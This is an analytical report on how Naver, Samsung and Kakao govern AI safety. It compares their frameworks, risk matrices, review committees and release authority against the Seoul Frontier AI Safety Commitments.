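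The committee may have discussed several products in confidence, or the working group may have settled every concern before it became serious. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the working group screens concerns well or passes none of them on. An agenda entry would help only if it were specific, because directors can discuss AI safety by listening to a presentation on the new framework without deciding whether to release anything.

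## When Naver's rules say a system must be held back

In ASF Beta, Naver described two situations in which it would not deploy an AI system. ASF 2.0, which followed two years later, has no such rule. Both frameworks sort systems with a small matrix, so applying each to the same product shows the effect of the change.

### The loss-of-control scale

ASF Beta covers two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. Naver (2024) defines loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning a future in which people can no longer influence AI systems. This definition excludes ordinary automation with today's AI.

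Naver's instrument for this risk is a timetable of reviews, which depends on how advanced a system is:

- Hyperscale AI, the very large systems at the bottom of the scale, has no review cycle.
- Frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, gets a review every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
- Future AI does not exist yet, and Naver will decide on its reviews later.

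Larger models are usually more capable, so Naver allows training compute to be used as an indicator of performance. Suppose it has just reviewed a model that took 10^24 operations to train. A successor that took 3 × 10^24 could wait for the next quarterly review, while one that took 7 × 10^24 would need a review at once. Naver did not specify whether to compare a new model with its predecessor or with the last model it reviewed. If it compared each model with its predecessor, it could triple the compute twice, to nine times the original amount, without an extra review. A quarterly review would still cover the change within three months.

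Training compute also does not capture some improvements. A better training method can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and an agent that gains access to email and payments can do more harm without any new training. The Korean version of Naver (2024) adds that loss-of-control risk does not grow steadily with performance, although some people think it could arise in very advanced systems. On that view, a sixfold rise is a good reason to reassess a system, but it does not measure well how dangerous the system is.

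The scale's larger weakness is that ASF Beta does not specify what reviewers should test, which results would be alarming, or how Naver would respond to them. Even if Naver carried out all four reviews a year and found something worrying, no rule would require it to hold the model back.

It is also uncertain whether any Naver model is on the quarterly review cycle. In ASF Beta, Naver calls its Korean-language model "hyperscale", which is also the name of the level without reviews. Naver may have meant only that the model is very large, and it may also count HyperCLOVA X as frontier AI, but it did not place any of its models on the scale.

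### The misuse matrix

ASF Beta defines misuse as using AI in a dangerous field such as biochemical weapons, or against its intended purpose. According to the Korean version, this risk does not depend on how advanced the system is. The matrix therefore applies to models of any size, whereas the Seoul promise covers only frontier AI.

Naver places a system in the matrix according to whether its purpose is general or special and how much it needs safety measures.

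| ASF Beta | Low need for safety measures | High need for safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: "withhold deployment" until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Risk identified: give access only to authorised users | High risk: "do not deploy" |

The English version gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special use. Read literally, this means Naver would supply a weapons tool to authorised customers. The Korean version's example is the development of biochemical substances, which makes more sense because a qualified laboratory might have a good reason to use a tool that the public should not have.

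The two versions also differ on when a hold ends. The English matrix says Naver withholds a general system until it has taken additional measures, while the Korean one says it waits until those measures have reduced the risk. A team that added a filter that rarely worked would meet only the English condition. The stricter reading is probably correct, because the English text around the matrix also requires Naver to reduce the risk sufficiently before it deploys the system.

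Naver also left some doubt about whether "do not deploy" is final. It introduced the cell as a case that might exist "in theory". In its press release of 17 June 2024, Naver wrote that it would withhold systems needing extensive safety measures, whatever their intended use, until their risks had fallen far enough. That would make "do not deploy" another temporary hold. Even so, an employee who thought a system too dangerous could cite either cell to argue that the launch had to wait.

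### The impact matrix

ASF 2.0 starts from those a service could harm, which Naver (2026) lists as users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". It combines each with three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. A team uses the resulting nine categories to help decide which risks to examine, then uses the matrix to determine how much it must do about them.

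A service belongs to the special domain if it involves high-impact AI, which the AI Basic Act defines as AI used in listed fields where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. All other services belong to the general domain, which Naver divides by how widely people will use each service.

| ASF 2.0 | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain | High risk: carry out an impact assessment before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards | Notable risk: set up safety measures in advance that suit the service and the risks of its field |
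| General domain | Notable risk, broad use: set up safety measures in advance that allow for many different purposes | Low risk, narrow use: set up safety measures that suit the service, then respond to problems and improve it after launch |

None of the four cells includes the option of not launching a service. An impact assessment, a structured review of the harm a project could do and the measures against it, might persuade managers to cancel a service. But Naver commits only to doing the assessment, not to acting on a bad result.

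In the general domain, the matrix pairs broad use with high impact and narrow use with low impact, so it omits systems that combine broad use with low impact or narrow use with high impact. For example, a weather summary may reach millions of people and do little harm, while a tool with a few hundred users may be dangerous. Naver's explanation covers the dangerous tool, because it places any general service with a high expected impact at the "notable" level. It does not classify the weather summary, though this would probably lead to some unnecessary caution at worst.

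A separate safety evaluation may catch what the matrix lets through. Naver examines whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, and then determines whether it meets "our safety standards". Naver has not published these standards, and ASF 2.0 does not attach any consequence to failing them, though Naver may well hold back services that fail.

### Three products in both matrices

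Suppose testers find that a general assistant gives usable instructions for making a poisonous gas at home. The team adds a filter, which blocks nine out of ten such requests in a second test.

Under ASF Beta, the assistant is a general-purpose system with a high need for safety measures, so Naver must withhold it. Naver also committed to keeping special-use capabilities out of general systems. With one request in ten still succeeding, the team would struggle to argue that it had reduced the risk enough, so Naver would delay the launch until it had a better filter.

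Under ASF 2.0, a general assistant probably does not fall into one of the fields listed in the Act just because someone asks it about chemistry. It would be a widely used general-domain service with a "notable" risk, for which the team must set up safety measures in advance. The filter is a safety measure, so the team has met that requirement. The safety evaluation might show that the filter is too weak, but whether the team would then delay the launch would depend on the unpublished standards and on whoever applied them.

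The outcomes differ even more for a specialist tool, such as software that designs compounds for chemical laboratories but would also design a nerve agent for any customer who asks. ASF Beta puts this tool in the "do not deploy" cell. ASF 2.0 requires an impact assessment and continued evaluation if the tool belongs to the special domain, and safety measures in advance if it does not. Naver could restrict the tool to authorised users as one of those measures, but the new matrix does not require that either.

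ASF 2.0 fits the personal agent that sends some emails to the wrong person better than the older instruments do. Those hardly apply, because nobody has misused the agent and people have not lost control of it in the extreme sense used in ASF Beta. ASF 2.0 covers harm that a service causes by itself, at least if the misdirected email costs someone money. Privacy is not among ASF 2.0's three protected values, although it is one of the AI ethics principles on Naver's website, where the company also describes a separate privacy programme.

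### Why Naver changed the framework

Naver says it made the change because it is adding AI to more of its services, including a shopping agent, and the same model can carry different risks in different services. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gave search, shopping and weather as examples. A wrong answer about a product could cost the user money, which is more serious than the nuisance of a wrong rain forecast.

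The second reason is that services now combine several models, whereas at the time of ASF Beta a generative AI service typically sent every request to one large model. The third is the AI Basic Act. Borrowing the Act's definition of high-impact AI lets Naver use one classification for both its own review and its legal duties.

These are good reasons for reviewing services as well as models, but they do not explain why Naver dropped the rules against deployment. It could have kept a ban on deployment as a fifth outcome for the rare system that no safeguard makes acceptable. The borrowed legal definition may even make such systems harder to spot, because a list of sensitive fields is a poor guide to what someone could do with a general assistant.

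Naver's description of the old framework also slightly understates what it covered. 박 (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, reported that the new criteria of context, use case and impact replaced a single standard centred on performance. That describes the loss-of-control scale fairly well, but the misuse matrix already took a system's purpose into account.

ASF 2.0 does not include the scale, the quarterly reviews or the sixfold trigger. Naver says it built the new risk categories on ASF Beta's misuse risks, and it does not mention loss of control. But it acknowledges that agents now reason and act by themselves within limits that users set, and it promises to examine whether this creates risks it needs to define.

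Dropping the scale can be defended, because Naver's models are unlikely to disempower humanity and a review without a pass mark may take up specialists' time that would be better spent on the shopping agent. But the quarterly review was the only time Naver had committed to examining its most capable models whether or not a new service was due. A smaller version, with a few tests of whether a model evades instructions or oversight, would have taken little work and would suit a company that is introducing agents.

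Naver has since published more about how it applies the new framework. 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, reported on 16 September that the company had issued its AI Safety Progress Report, with examples from real services. The headline figures in 이데일리's article of the same day were 110 risks and 10,000 checks. These figures suggest serious testing, but they do not show how many failures Naver would accept before postponing a launch.

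### Whether ASF Beta is still in force

Naver's website still carries ASF Beta in both languages, and the covers now name the new AI Safety Center as the document's manager. Naver (2024) posted the framework on its HyperCLOVA X site in August 2024 without that line. The update suggests that the framework still matters, but it may have been only housekeeping, since the text still lists the Future AI Center as one of the responsible bodies.

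Other evidence suggests that ASF 2.0 has replaced the 2024 framework. Naver's AI safety page presents only ASF 2.0 and offers no other version for download. Lee described ASF 2.0 as an updated version of the 2024 framework, and an update normally replaces the earlier version. The first version's name, "Beta", also suggests that Naver never meant it to be permanent.

ASF 2.0 neither repeals ASF Beta nor confirms that it still applies. Most likely, service teams now follow ASF 2.0 and nobody has formally decided whether the older rules still apply. In a dispute over the assistant with the weak filter, a reviewer could cite the rule to "withhold deployment", and the product manager could reply that it had lapsed in July. Naver could resolve this by stating on its website whether ASF Beta is still in force.

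### Both versions and the Seoul promise

In Seoul, Naver promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to withhold any frontier system whose risks it could not keep below them. It published its safety framework, ASF Beta, less than four weeks later, well ahead of the deadline.

ASF Beta fulfils part of the Seoul promise. Its "do not deploy" cell is a kind of threshold for misuse, and Naver gave a dangerous field as an example. But Naver did not explain how to tell a high need for safety measures from a low one, so two careful reviewers could put the same system in different cells. ASF Beta has no threshold for loss of control, since the sixfold rise only brings forward a review. The Seoul promise also covers development, while ASF Beta's rules hold back only deployment. Naver could therefore keep a model in its data centres without breaking those rules, even if simply having the model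 was dangerous, for instance because someone might steal it.

ASF 2.0 on its own falls further short of the promise. Its safety standards may contain thresholds, but outsiders cannot check whether they do, and the highest risk level Naver has made public leads to an assessment, not a refusal. Naver could still keep the promise through internal rules, but employees and customers would then have much less to hold the company to.

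Most of Naver's products probably fall outside the promise because they are not frontier AI. In ASF 2.0, however, Naver describes ASF Beta as its framework for the risks of frontier AI models. If ASF Beta has lapsed, Naver has no published rules specifically for such models while it develops a much larger HyperCLOVA X. If ASF Beta still applies, a quarterly cycle that began in June 2024 would have produced nine reviews of any frontier model by now. Naver could show that the rules are still in force by publishing the result of the latest review.

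## Samsung's AI Governance Council and the committee chaired by its chief executive

Samsung Electronics, the other Korean company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published its five-page *AI Safety Framework* around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework explains how staff test a model and deal with the faults they find, but it has no rule for holding a product back. The senior people who might make such a decision sit on two bodies that Samsung describes elsewhere: an AI Governance Council, which brings together several departments, and an AI Strategy Committee under the chief executive.

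### Tests for AI that runs on the device

The framework covers only on-device AI, which runs on the phone or appliance itself. A Galaxy feature that sends the user's request to a data centre is not covered, even if it appears in the same menu as an on-device feature. Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page, last updated on 26 June 2026, describes safety tests for generative AI without limiting them to on-device features. Staff may therefore also test features that use a data centre, but the page does not set out a procedure for them.

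Samsung's checks begin with the training data. Staff specify what a dataset should contain, assess its quality and risks, monitor its collection, verify the result and register it. They then track it with a data card, a standard record of what they know about the data. Models get similar cards, and staff also assess each model's fairness, transparency and accountability. Samsung's firmest rule on AI, stated on its ethics page, is that it discards any data containing biased content. Since most ordinary text contains some bias, someone presumably decides how much is too much.

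Each model then undergoes a safety evaluation, which uses public benchmarks to measure such things as toxicity, bias and truthfulness. The evaluation and the red team's attacks go through four phases:

- **Planning:** The evaluators and the model's developers work out what could go wrong and what to test.
- **Analysis and design:** The evaluators assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and other models to compare it with, and design the attacks.
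- **Evaluation and testing:** They run the comparison, and the red team attacks the model by hand and with automated tools in an isolated environment. The developers receive interim reports and can comment on them.
- **Operation and maintenance:** After the final report, the evaluators plan a second assessment, and the developers choose a remedy.

The developers thus help choose the tests and see the results before they are final. They know the system best and may notice if a tester has misunderstood a feature's purpose. But they could also steer the tests away from an embarrassing weakness or persuade the testers to soften a bad result before the final report.

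The comparison with other models has a similar drawback, because Samsung's framework does not set a fixed maximum for the rate of abusive answers. If the reference models give abusive answers to 5 percent of hostile prompts, a new model that does so for 4 percent looks good.

### Who acts after a failed test

Suppose the red team can easily get a phone's writing assistant to compose threatening messages. The evaluation team reports this and plans to assess the assistant again. Before that second assessment, the development team considers remedies, such as retraining the model or using a safer one, and "adopts the most appropriate one".

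This division of work is sensible because the people who check the remedy did not choose it. But Samsung does not require the launch to wait for the second assessment, and the evaluators have no stated power to delay it. The phase's name, "Operation & Maintenance", suggests that the product may already be in use by the time of that assessment, although the option of choosing a safer model "to deploy" points to a decision before launch. If the assistant failed again, the framework would give the evaluators no next step.

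Samsung is much stricter about hardware than about AI. Samsung (2026) states in its sustainability report that it tests a new product's performance, reliability and safety at each stage of development and releases only products that meet all the criteria. Company-wide teams also run three checkpoints, the last during preparation for mass production. An engineer can therefore cite a published rule against releasing a phone whose battery overheats, but has no such rule to cite if the writing assistant composes threats.

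Part of the difference is reasonable, since a software update can correct an assistant but not a battery that catches fire. The hardware tests may also partly cover AI features, because the whole phone has to pass them. They are less likely to cover a feature that Samsung adds to phones people already own.

### What the council can do

The AI Governance Council includes the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team. According to Samsung, it provides "support, education, and oversight" for AI development processes and developer tools. Samsung does not mention individual products in this remit, so the council could require every team to fill in a model card without ever discussing a specific product such as the writing assistant.

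Samsung does not define "oversight", which might include ordering a team to change its product. It is clearer about privacy, where the Privacy Steering Committee, under the chief privacy officer, "decides on" policies and safeguards. Samsung reports that its system for reviewing privacy questions handled 8,897 cases in 2025, but the report's AI chapter has no comparable figure for models that the council examined or changed.

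The council reports important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, which discusses them. Samsung does not explain what makes an issue important. It has published far more about another committee under the chief executive, which it set up in 2024 to deal with product quality. *Customer Safety & Quality* describes that committee.

| | Quality Innovation Committee | AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
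| Chair | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Other members | Chief financial officer, chief technology officer and heads of the business units | Not stated |
| Meetings | Monthly | Not stated |
| Work on new products | Reviews the quality risks of new models | Discusses important issues from the AI Governance Council |

The quality committee routinely reviews new models, so it can find problems without anyone having to escalate them. The AI committee seems to rely on the council to refer cases to it. It could be much more useful if it also reviewed every major AI feature before launch, and the two committees could probably do this in the same monthly meeting.

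### The AI Strategy Team's different jobs

The AI Strategy Team is involved at almost every level. Samsung says the team plans AI strategy and governance with strategy groups in the businesses and checks that the plans are carried out. It also manages the safety processes under the safety framework. The team belongs to the council and runs the chief executive's committee, to which the council reports.

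So the team both promotes AI and oversees it. Its conflict of interest is milder than a business unit's because it does not sell phones. It also knows the company's plans early, so it can raise safety problems while they are still easy to fix. But strategists who have told the chief executive that a feature is essential will be reluctant to return months later with reasons to postpone it. If another department objected to the feature, the team would help decide whether the objection was important enough for the committee, and would presumably help prepare the meeting.

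The Compliance Team is the most likely check on the AI Strategy Team and the chief executive. Its head attends every board meeting and reports major issues to the directors, so a concern could reach the board even if the other two considered it unimportant. This route should work well when a launch might break the law. It is less certain to work for a product that is legal but unsafe, since the head of compliance may not consider that a compliance issue.

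### Whether concerns reach the board

Samsung has given different accounts of who receives the issues the council raises. Samsung's older *AI Ethics Principles* calls the body the AI Ethics Council and has it reporting important issues to the board's sustainability committee. Samsung did not then list the AI Strategy Team as a member. According to the web page of June 2026, the council reports issues to the chief executive's committee.

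Yet in the sustainability report published the same month, the issues still go to the board committee. The sentence about the board may be left over from an earlier edition, since the report calls the same body the AI Governance Council and, two sentences later, the AI Ethics Council. Or concerns may go to both the board committee and the chief executive's body, since Samsung writes in the same chapter that the two lead its AI ethics work together.

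The difference would matter if the chief executive wanted a launch that the council opposed. Samsung's two chief executives both sit on the board, but the sustainability committee consists of five independent directors. The committee can meet with 24 hours' notice and by conference call, according to Samsung's *Sustainability Committee*.

The committee's stated responsibilities, however, are sustainability strategy and shareholder value, not product launches. It met five times in 2025 and discussed topics such as shareholder returns, climate and workplace safety. Samsung's published agendas, which run to November 2025, don't mention AI, although they include an item on the Quality Innovation Committee in January 2025. The directors may have discussed AI under a broader heading or at a full board meeting. Judging by the agendas, though, it is unlikely that the council regularly sent them disputes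 about AI products.

The Samsung Compliance Committee, an outside body, monitors Samsung Electronics and seven other companies in the group. It meets monthly, accepts reports of compliance violations and makes recommendations. In November 2026 it held a workshop for about 80 people on AI's legal and ethical risks, according to *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (황, 2026). An employee could report a concern about an unlawful product to the committee, but Samsung does not describe the committee as having the power to stop a launch.

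### Phones, appliances and chips

Samsung runs devices and semiconductors as separate divisions, each headed by one of its chief executives. The safety framework covers consumer electronics, so it belongs to the device division. The chip division has its own centre for applying AI to chip design and manufacturing, according to *삼성전자 전영현 "에이전틱 AI, 일하는 방식·조직문화 근본적으로 바꿀 것"* (황 and 박, 2026). Toxicity benchmarks would be of little use there, because the likely harm is a faulty chip or a leak of a customer's design.

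The AI Governance Council may cover both the chip and device divisions. In its sustainability report, Samsung assigns each environmental committee to one division but lists the council without a division. The AI Strategy Team also works with strategy groups in each business. Most likely, the company's ethics principles and compulsory AI ethics training apply to the chip division, while the product tests apply only to devices.

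Samsung's certification covers even less. In 2023 its home appliance business became the first in Korea to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly. The Korean Standards Association checked how the business handles issues such as security, fairness and data quality, from planning a product to disposing of it. The certificate is useful outside evidence that the business has a management system, but it does not certify that any particular product is safe. It also does not cover phones, where most people use Samsung's AI.

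### The Seoul promise that Samsung leaves out

Samsung writes on its ethics page and in the sustainability report that it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled its commitments under the pledge in February 2025, partly by announcing its safety framework. It does not mention in either place that it also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

This description of the framework is strange, because only the Frontier Commitments required one. Samsung may have wanted to avoid suggesting that its phones contain frontier AI, or the person who wrote the page may have confused the two promises.

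The framework lacks the thresholds that the Commitments call for. Samsung does not describe any severe risk that it would find intolerable, or promise to withhold a model whose risks it cannot reduce. The closest it comes is its ethics page, which lists "dangerous information" among the risks that its staff test for but does not specify what level would be unacceptable.

Samsung has a fairly good defence, since a model small enough to run on a phone probably falls outside the Commitments. When Galaxy phones use Google's models, Google is better placed to assess severe risks, and it has signed the Commitments itself. But Samsung does not make this argument in the framework, and the argument would not cover a much larger model of its own. The company made an operating profit of 57.2 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, so it could certainly afford to train one. It could address this by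 promising to publish thresholds before it starts.

### The case for a decision by the chief executive

A new project shows why Samsung might want its chief executive to settle disputes about AI. The mobile business gained a Home AI team in a reorganisation that took effect on 1 December 2026. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익*, interpreted this as a plan to make the phone the centre of an AI system that controls refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances.

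Suppose the phone sometimes misunderstands a request and switches off the refrigerator. The mobile business might want the appliance to ask for confirmation, while the appliance business might want the phone's model repaired first. The council could discuss this for weeks, whereas the chief executive in charge of devices could decide in one meeting, move engineers to the problem and tell the sales staff that the launch would be late. The board would also know whom to hold responsible if the decision turned out badly.

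The arrangement has become somewhat more independent since November. Both chief executives kept their posts in the annual reshuffle (The Korea Herald, *Samsung opts for leadership stability in annual postings reshuffle amid record earnings*, 2026) but handed over important business units they had also been running (김, *삼성전자, '부문장은 미래·사업부장은 실적'…이번 주 임원 인사로 세대교체 잇는다*, 2026). Roh Tae-moon, who heads the device division, no longer also runs the mobile business. A dispute about a phone would now come to Roh from another executive's unit, although the division's results still depend heavily on phone sales.

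However, responsibility for the result is weaker than it looks. Samsung has included sustainability indicators in its executives' performance evaluations since 2021. The examples it gives include carbon emissions, regulatory compliance and accessibility, but not AI safety. The chief executives are also under pressure to move quickly. In June 2026 Edaily reported that Samsung planned to have them personally lead AI adoption in the group's companies. That plan mainly concerns how employees work, but executives who have to show rapid progress there may be less patient about delays elsewhere.

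Robots are the hardest case. In July 2026 Samsung set up a robotics unit that reports directly to its chief executive (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth*). Roh still headed it after the reshuffle, and Samsung reportedly plans to show a humanoid robot in Las Vegas in January 2027 (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치*). Samsung does not say which of its chief executives chairs the AI Strategy Committee, but Roh is the likelier choice because the committee's work seems to centre on devices. If he is the chair, an objection to selling the robot would go to the person who runs the robot business, so the independent directors would be better placed to decide on it.

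## How Kakao manages AI risk across its group of companies

Unlike Naver and Samsung, Kakao has published a rule on who approves the release of an AI model. Its executives approve the release after a safety team and a company-wide risk committee have examined the model. The rule applies only to Kakao itself. Affiliates such as KakaoBank and Kakao Pay launch their own AI products, and a separate committee sets common standards for the whole group.

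### The Kakao AI Safety Initiative

Kakao presented its AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, at its developer conference in October 2024. Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024) describes the initiative as guidelines that cover an AI system from design and testing to deployment and later updates. The initiative combines ethics principles, a risk management cycle and a decision-making structure.

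The principles come from guidelines that Kakao adopted for the group in March 2023. The original nine cover matters such as discrimination, transparency and privacy. In autumn 2024 Kakao added a tenth, on people who depend on AI so heavily that they lose some autonomy or put their safety at risk. A reviewer could cite it against a companion chatbot even if all the chatbot's answers were accurate. But Kakao promises only to "strive" to prevent such dependence, so the reviewer would still have to argue about what level of dependence is excessive.

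In the risk cycle, staff identify a risk, assess it and respond to it, then start again as the system changes. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* classifies a risk as technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a person does. Kakao expects this distinction to make it easier to set priorities and choose a response.

Suppose an assistant in KakaoTalk posts a user's private note in a group chat. If the model misunderstood the request, the risk is technical, and engineers might retrain the model. If another user tricked the assistant into revealing the note, the risk is ethical, and Kakao might block that kind of request. But both kinds of cause can contribute, as when a developer carelessly gives the assistant access to every note and the model then picks the wrong chat. A team that had to choose one label might fix only one cause. The labels can also mislead,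 because discrimination that nobody intended would apparently count as a technical risk.

Kakao's outline of the initiative does not set a risk level at which the company must withhold a model. Kakao never promised to set one, since it signed only the looser Seoul AI Business Pledge.

### Three levels of review

The first level is AI Safety, a dedicated organisation Kakao created in April 2024. According to the group's annual technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), AI Safety runs the risk cycle for all of Kakao's own AI models and services. When a product team asks for a review, AI Safety consults legal, privacy, security and public relations staff, then sends back comments and safety test results. The team makes improvements, and AI Safety gives a final opinion.

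The second level is the Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Committee, which has dealt with all risks across the company since December 2022. It reviews and must agree to AI Safety's assessments, and it chooses which matters go to the executives for a decision.

The executives are the top level and give final approval to deploy models that have completed the risk assessment. Kakao's own diagram shows management at this level, although Asia Economy called it the "highest decision-making body", which could suggest the board of directors. Kakao does not name the executives or explain whether they decide together or leave the decision to the chief executive, Shina Chung.

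Under this rule, a model should not be released until its assessment is finished, so AI Safety can probably delay a launch by asking for another test. But it has no stated power to refuse a launch. If it concluded that the KakaoTalk assistant still leaked too many notes, the executives could approve the assistant anyway.

The ERM Committee's role is less clear. If the executives approve every model, the committee only chooses which problems to raise with them. If they see only the cases the committee selects, it can in effect approve the other models itself, much as Naver's working group can. The first reading fits Kakao's wording better, though it would require a great many approvals because Kakao constantly updates its services.

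The committee holds its regular meeting on the last Thursday of each month. A team that finished its tests a day later would have to wait about four weeks, ask for a special meeting, or go to the executives without the committee's agreement. Kakao has not published a rule for this case.

In 2024 AI Safety was part of Kanana X, the unit in charge of Kakao's AI services, so those who tested a service had the same boss as those who wanted to launch it. Kakao also asked AI Safety to improve the public image of its AI, which gave the team little incentive to announce a delay. The ERM Committee is better placed to object because it covers the whole company, but it depends on AI Safety for technical evidence.

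The closeness has had practical benefits. AI Safety developed a filter, now called Kanana Safeguard, that screens user requests and AI answers and accounts for Korean language and culture. Kakao uses it in its main AI services and, according to Kakao (2026), agreed in June 2026 to offer it on KT Cloud's platform along with systems for safety evaluation and red teaming. Kakao also worked with a Korean standards association and the university KAIST on AssurAI, a public set of 11,480 items for testing generative AI. AI Safety therefore has technical skill, but it is partly judging its own work when it tests a service that relies on its filter.

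The environmental, social and governance (ESG) Committee of Kakao's board "reviews and approves material issues and non-financial risks", according to Kakao. Those risks could include a serious AI fault. But the committee has no stated role in approving releases, and the review under Kakao ASI ends with the executives.

### From discussion group to "control tower"

The group-level bodies are older than Kakao ASI. In July 2022 Kakao set up a Technology Ethics Committee under the head of its technology division, with chief technology officers from its affiliates as members, according to Kang's *Kakao Establishes Korea's First 'Technology Ethics Committee' to Strengthen Social Responsibility*. Eight companies took part, and each was also to create its own ethics organisation. Kakao later described the committee as a consensus body in which the companies compared their practices and agreed on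 a general direction.

In April 2024 the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee replaced it. Kakao calls the new body a "control tower" that sets common policies and checks for risks in advance. It sits under the ESG Committee of the Corporate Alignment Council (CA Council), which coordinates the group. This ESG Committee is separate from the board's. Ten companies joined, and their heads of technology ethics meet monthly to set the direction. Managers hold a second monthly meeting to work out how to put it into practice.

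The subcommittee's first chair was Lee Sang-ho, who also led Kanana X. Lee was therefore responsible for Kakao's AI services, the people who tested them and the whole group's ethics policies. By July 2026 the subcommittee was called the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee and had a new chair, Kim Se-woong. The change of chair makes the subcommittee more independent only if Kim does not also run an AI business.

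The subcommittee's main instrument is a checklist. It grew out of a self-assessment tool with 63 questions, which Kakao tried out in a pilot and then reduced to seven essential matters, including bias and transparency, so that every company could use it. The checklist follows an AI service through four stages:

- planning and design;
- data collection and processing;
- model development;
- operation and monitoring.

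Before a launch, the affiliate's technology or AI leader completes the checklist and the legal staff review it. The affiliate's chief executive signs it, and the affiliate submits it to the subcommittee, which keeps it on file. Kakao acknowledges that a completed checklist cannot guarantee that a service is free of risk.

### Whether the group can bind an affiliate

The checklist itself seems to be binding group policy. Kakao writes that every affiliate must pass it before releasing or updating an AI service, and Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* (2024) also describes it as mandatory.

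The affiliate's staff answer the checklist questions, and its chief executive decides whether the answers are good enough. Kakao does not mention any power for the subcommittee to reject a completed checklist or delay a launch until it has read one.

Other descriptions also suggest an advisory role. Kakao calls the CA Council the group's "highest consultative body", which coordinates interests and builds consensus. In the 2024 ethics report, the chief technology officer of Kakao Enterprise, the group's cloud company, called the subcommittee an independent advisory body. If a senior manager at a participating company sees it that way, "control tower" is probably an exaggeration.

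Kakao Pay, for example, has an AI service that analyses customers' insurance. Suppose tests showed that it often recommended cover that customers already had. Kakao Pay's lawyers could review the checklist, its chief executive could sign it, and the service could go live with the fault. The subcommittee might notice the problem in the file and object. Kakao Pay would presumably take an objection from the group seriously, but the published procedure would not require it to wait for one before launching the service.

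There are good reasons to leave such decisions with the affiliates. Kakao Pay's staff understand insurance better than the technology chief of a games company, and Kakao Pay has to deal with the customers if something goes wrong. The subcommittee's members would also be judging each other's products, which might make them reluctant to reject one. But a fault at one affiliate can damage trust in the Kakao name across the group, and the other companies have no formal way to prevent one.

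How much authority reviewers have therefore depends on the affiliate. The 2024 report describes quite different arrangements:

| Company | Who reviews AI | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | AI Safety, then the ERM Committee | Executives |
| KakaoBank | AI governance team | Chief AI governance officer, for high-risk models |
| Kakao Entertainment | Technology ethics committee, which advises | Executives |
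| Kakao Healthcare | Technology ethics committee | The same committee, on ethics questions |
| Kakao Pay | Technology ethics committee under the chief technology officer | Chief executive signs the group checklist |

KakaoBank has the clearest release authority. Its AI governance team, which is part of IT audit, rates each model as high, medium or low risk, using information from the developers. Developers of high-risk and medium-risk models must meet a list of requirements for each stage of the model's life, and the governance team checks their answers and can ask for corrections. The chief AI governance officer must then approve any high-risk model. The requirements are voluntary for low-risk models, so it helps that developers don't rate their own models.

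This is close to a power to hold a release, although Kakao does not report how many models received each rating or whether the officer ever refused to approve a model. The bank adopted its policy in September 2023, before the group subcommittee existed. The group's strictest procedure therefore came from an affiliate, and the subcommittee could ask other affiliates to copy it.

Another group body, the Compliance and Trust Committee, has evaluated compliance at Kakao companies since 2025. Five of these companies attended its June 2026 workshop, which also covered technology ethics, according to Digital Today's *Kakao compliance trust committee holds 2026 workshop checks affiliate compliance systems* (2026). The committee is independent of the affiliates. Its evaluations might reveal that a company had ignored the checklist, but Kakao describes the committee's work as support, not product approval.

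### What the ethics reports count

Kakao counts 40 activities by the subcommittee and the affiliates in its 2024 ethics report, 20 of them under safety and trust. The 40 include work other than safety reviews, such as a simpler guide to KakaoTalk for people who find the app difficult and a service for ordering taxis at convenience stores.

Kakao names only four new AI services or features that went through a technology ethics review in 2024. Kakao Pay reviewed a chatbot about shares in February and the insurance service in October. Kakao Enterprise reviewed a test version of an AI search service in October and a call-centre product in November. Kakao does not name any service of its own that AI Safety reviewed, or mention any launch that a company in the group delayed or refused.

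Kakao Pay also checked the algorithms in 12 financial services, eight of which compare loans. Its staff looked for changes to the algorithms and assessed whether they were appropriate. When someone alters one of the relevant files, the system sends an automatic alert and two departments examine the reason. This control is useful after launch because a loan comparison that was fair at first could later start to favour certain lenders.

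The clearest change to an algorithm already in use came from outside pressure. Kakao Mobility's taxi app used to offer a ride first to a driver chosen by its AI, based partly on how often drivers accepted rides. In 2024, after repeated requests from taxi operators' associations, the company began offering each ride simultaneously to that driver and to the driver who could arrive soonest. Persistent pressure from operators with a direct interest in the system may have been more effective than an internal ethics review.

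Kakao's 2025 report, published on 31 December 2025, introduced a checklist for protecting children and teenagers. The subcommittee based it on the United Nations children's rights convention, a UNICEF assessment method and Korean rules on youth protection, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025). Kakao also made an ethics training video and "encouraged" the affiliates to use it, according to Digital Today's *Kakao publishes 2025 technology ethics report practicing technology for people* (2025). Neither article gives the number of reviews.

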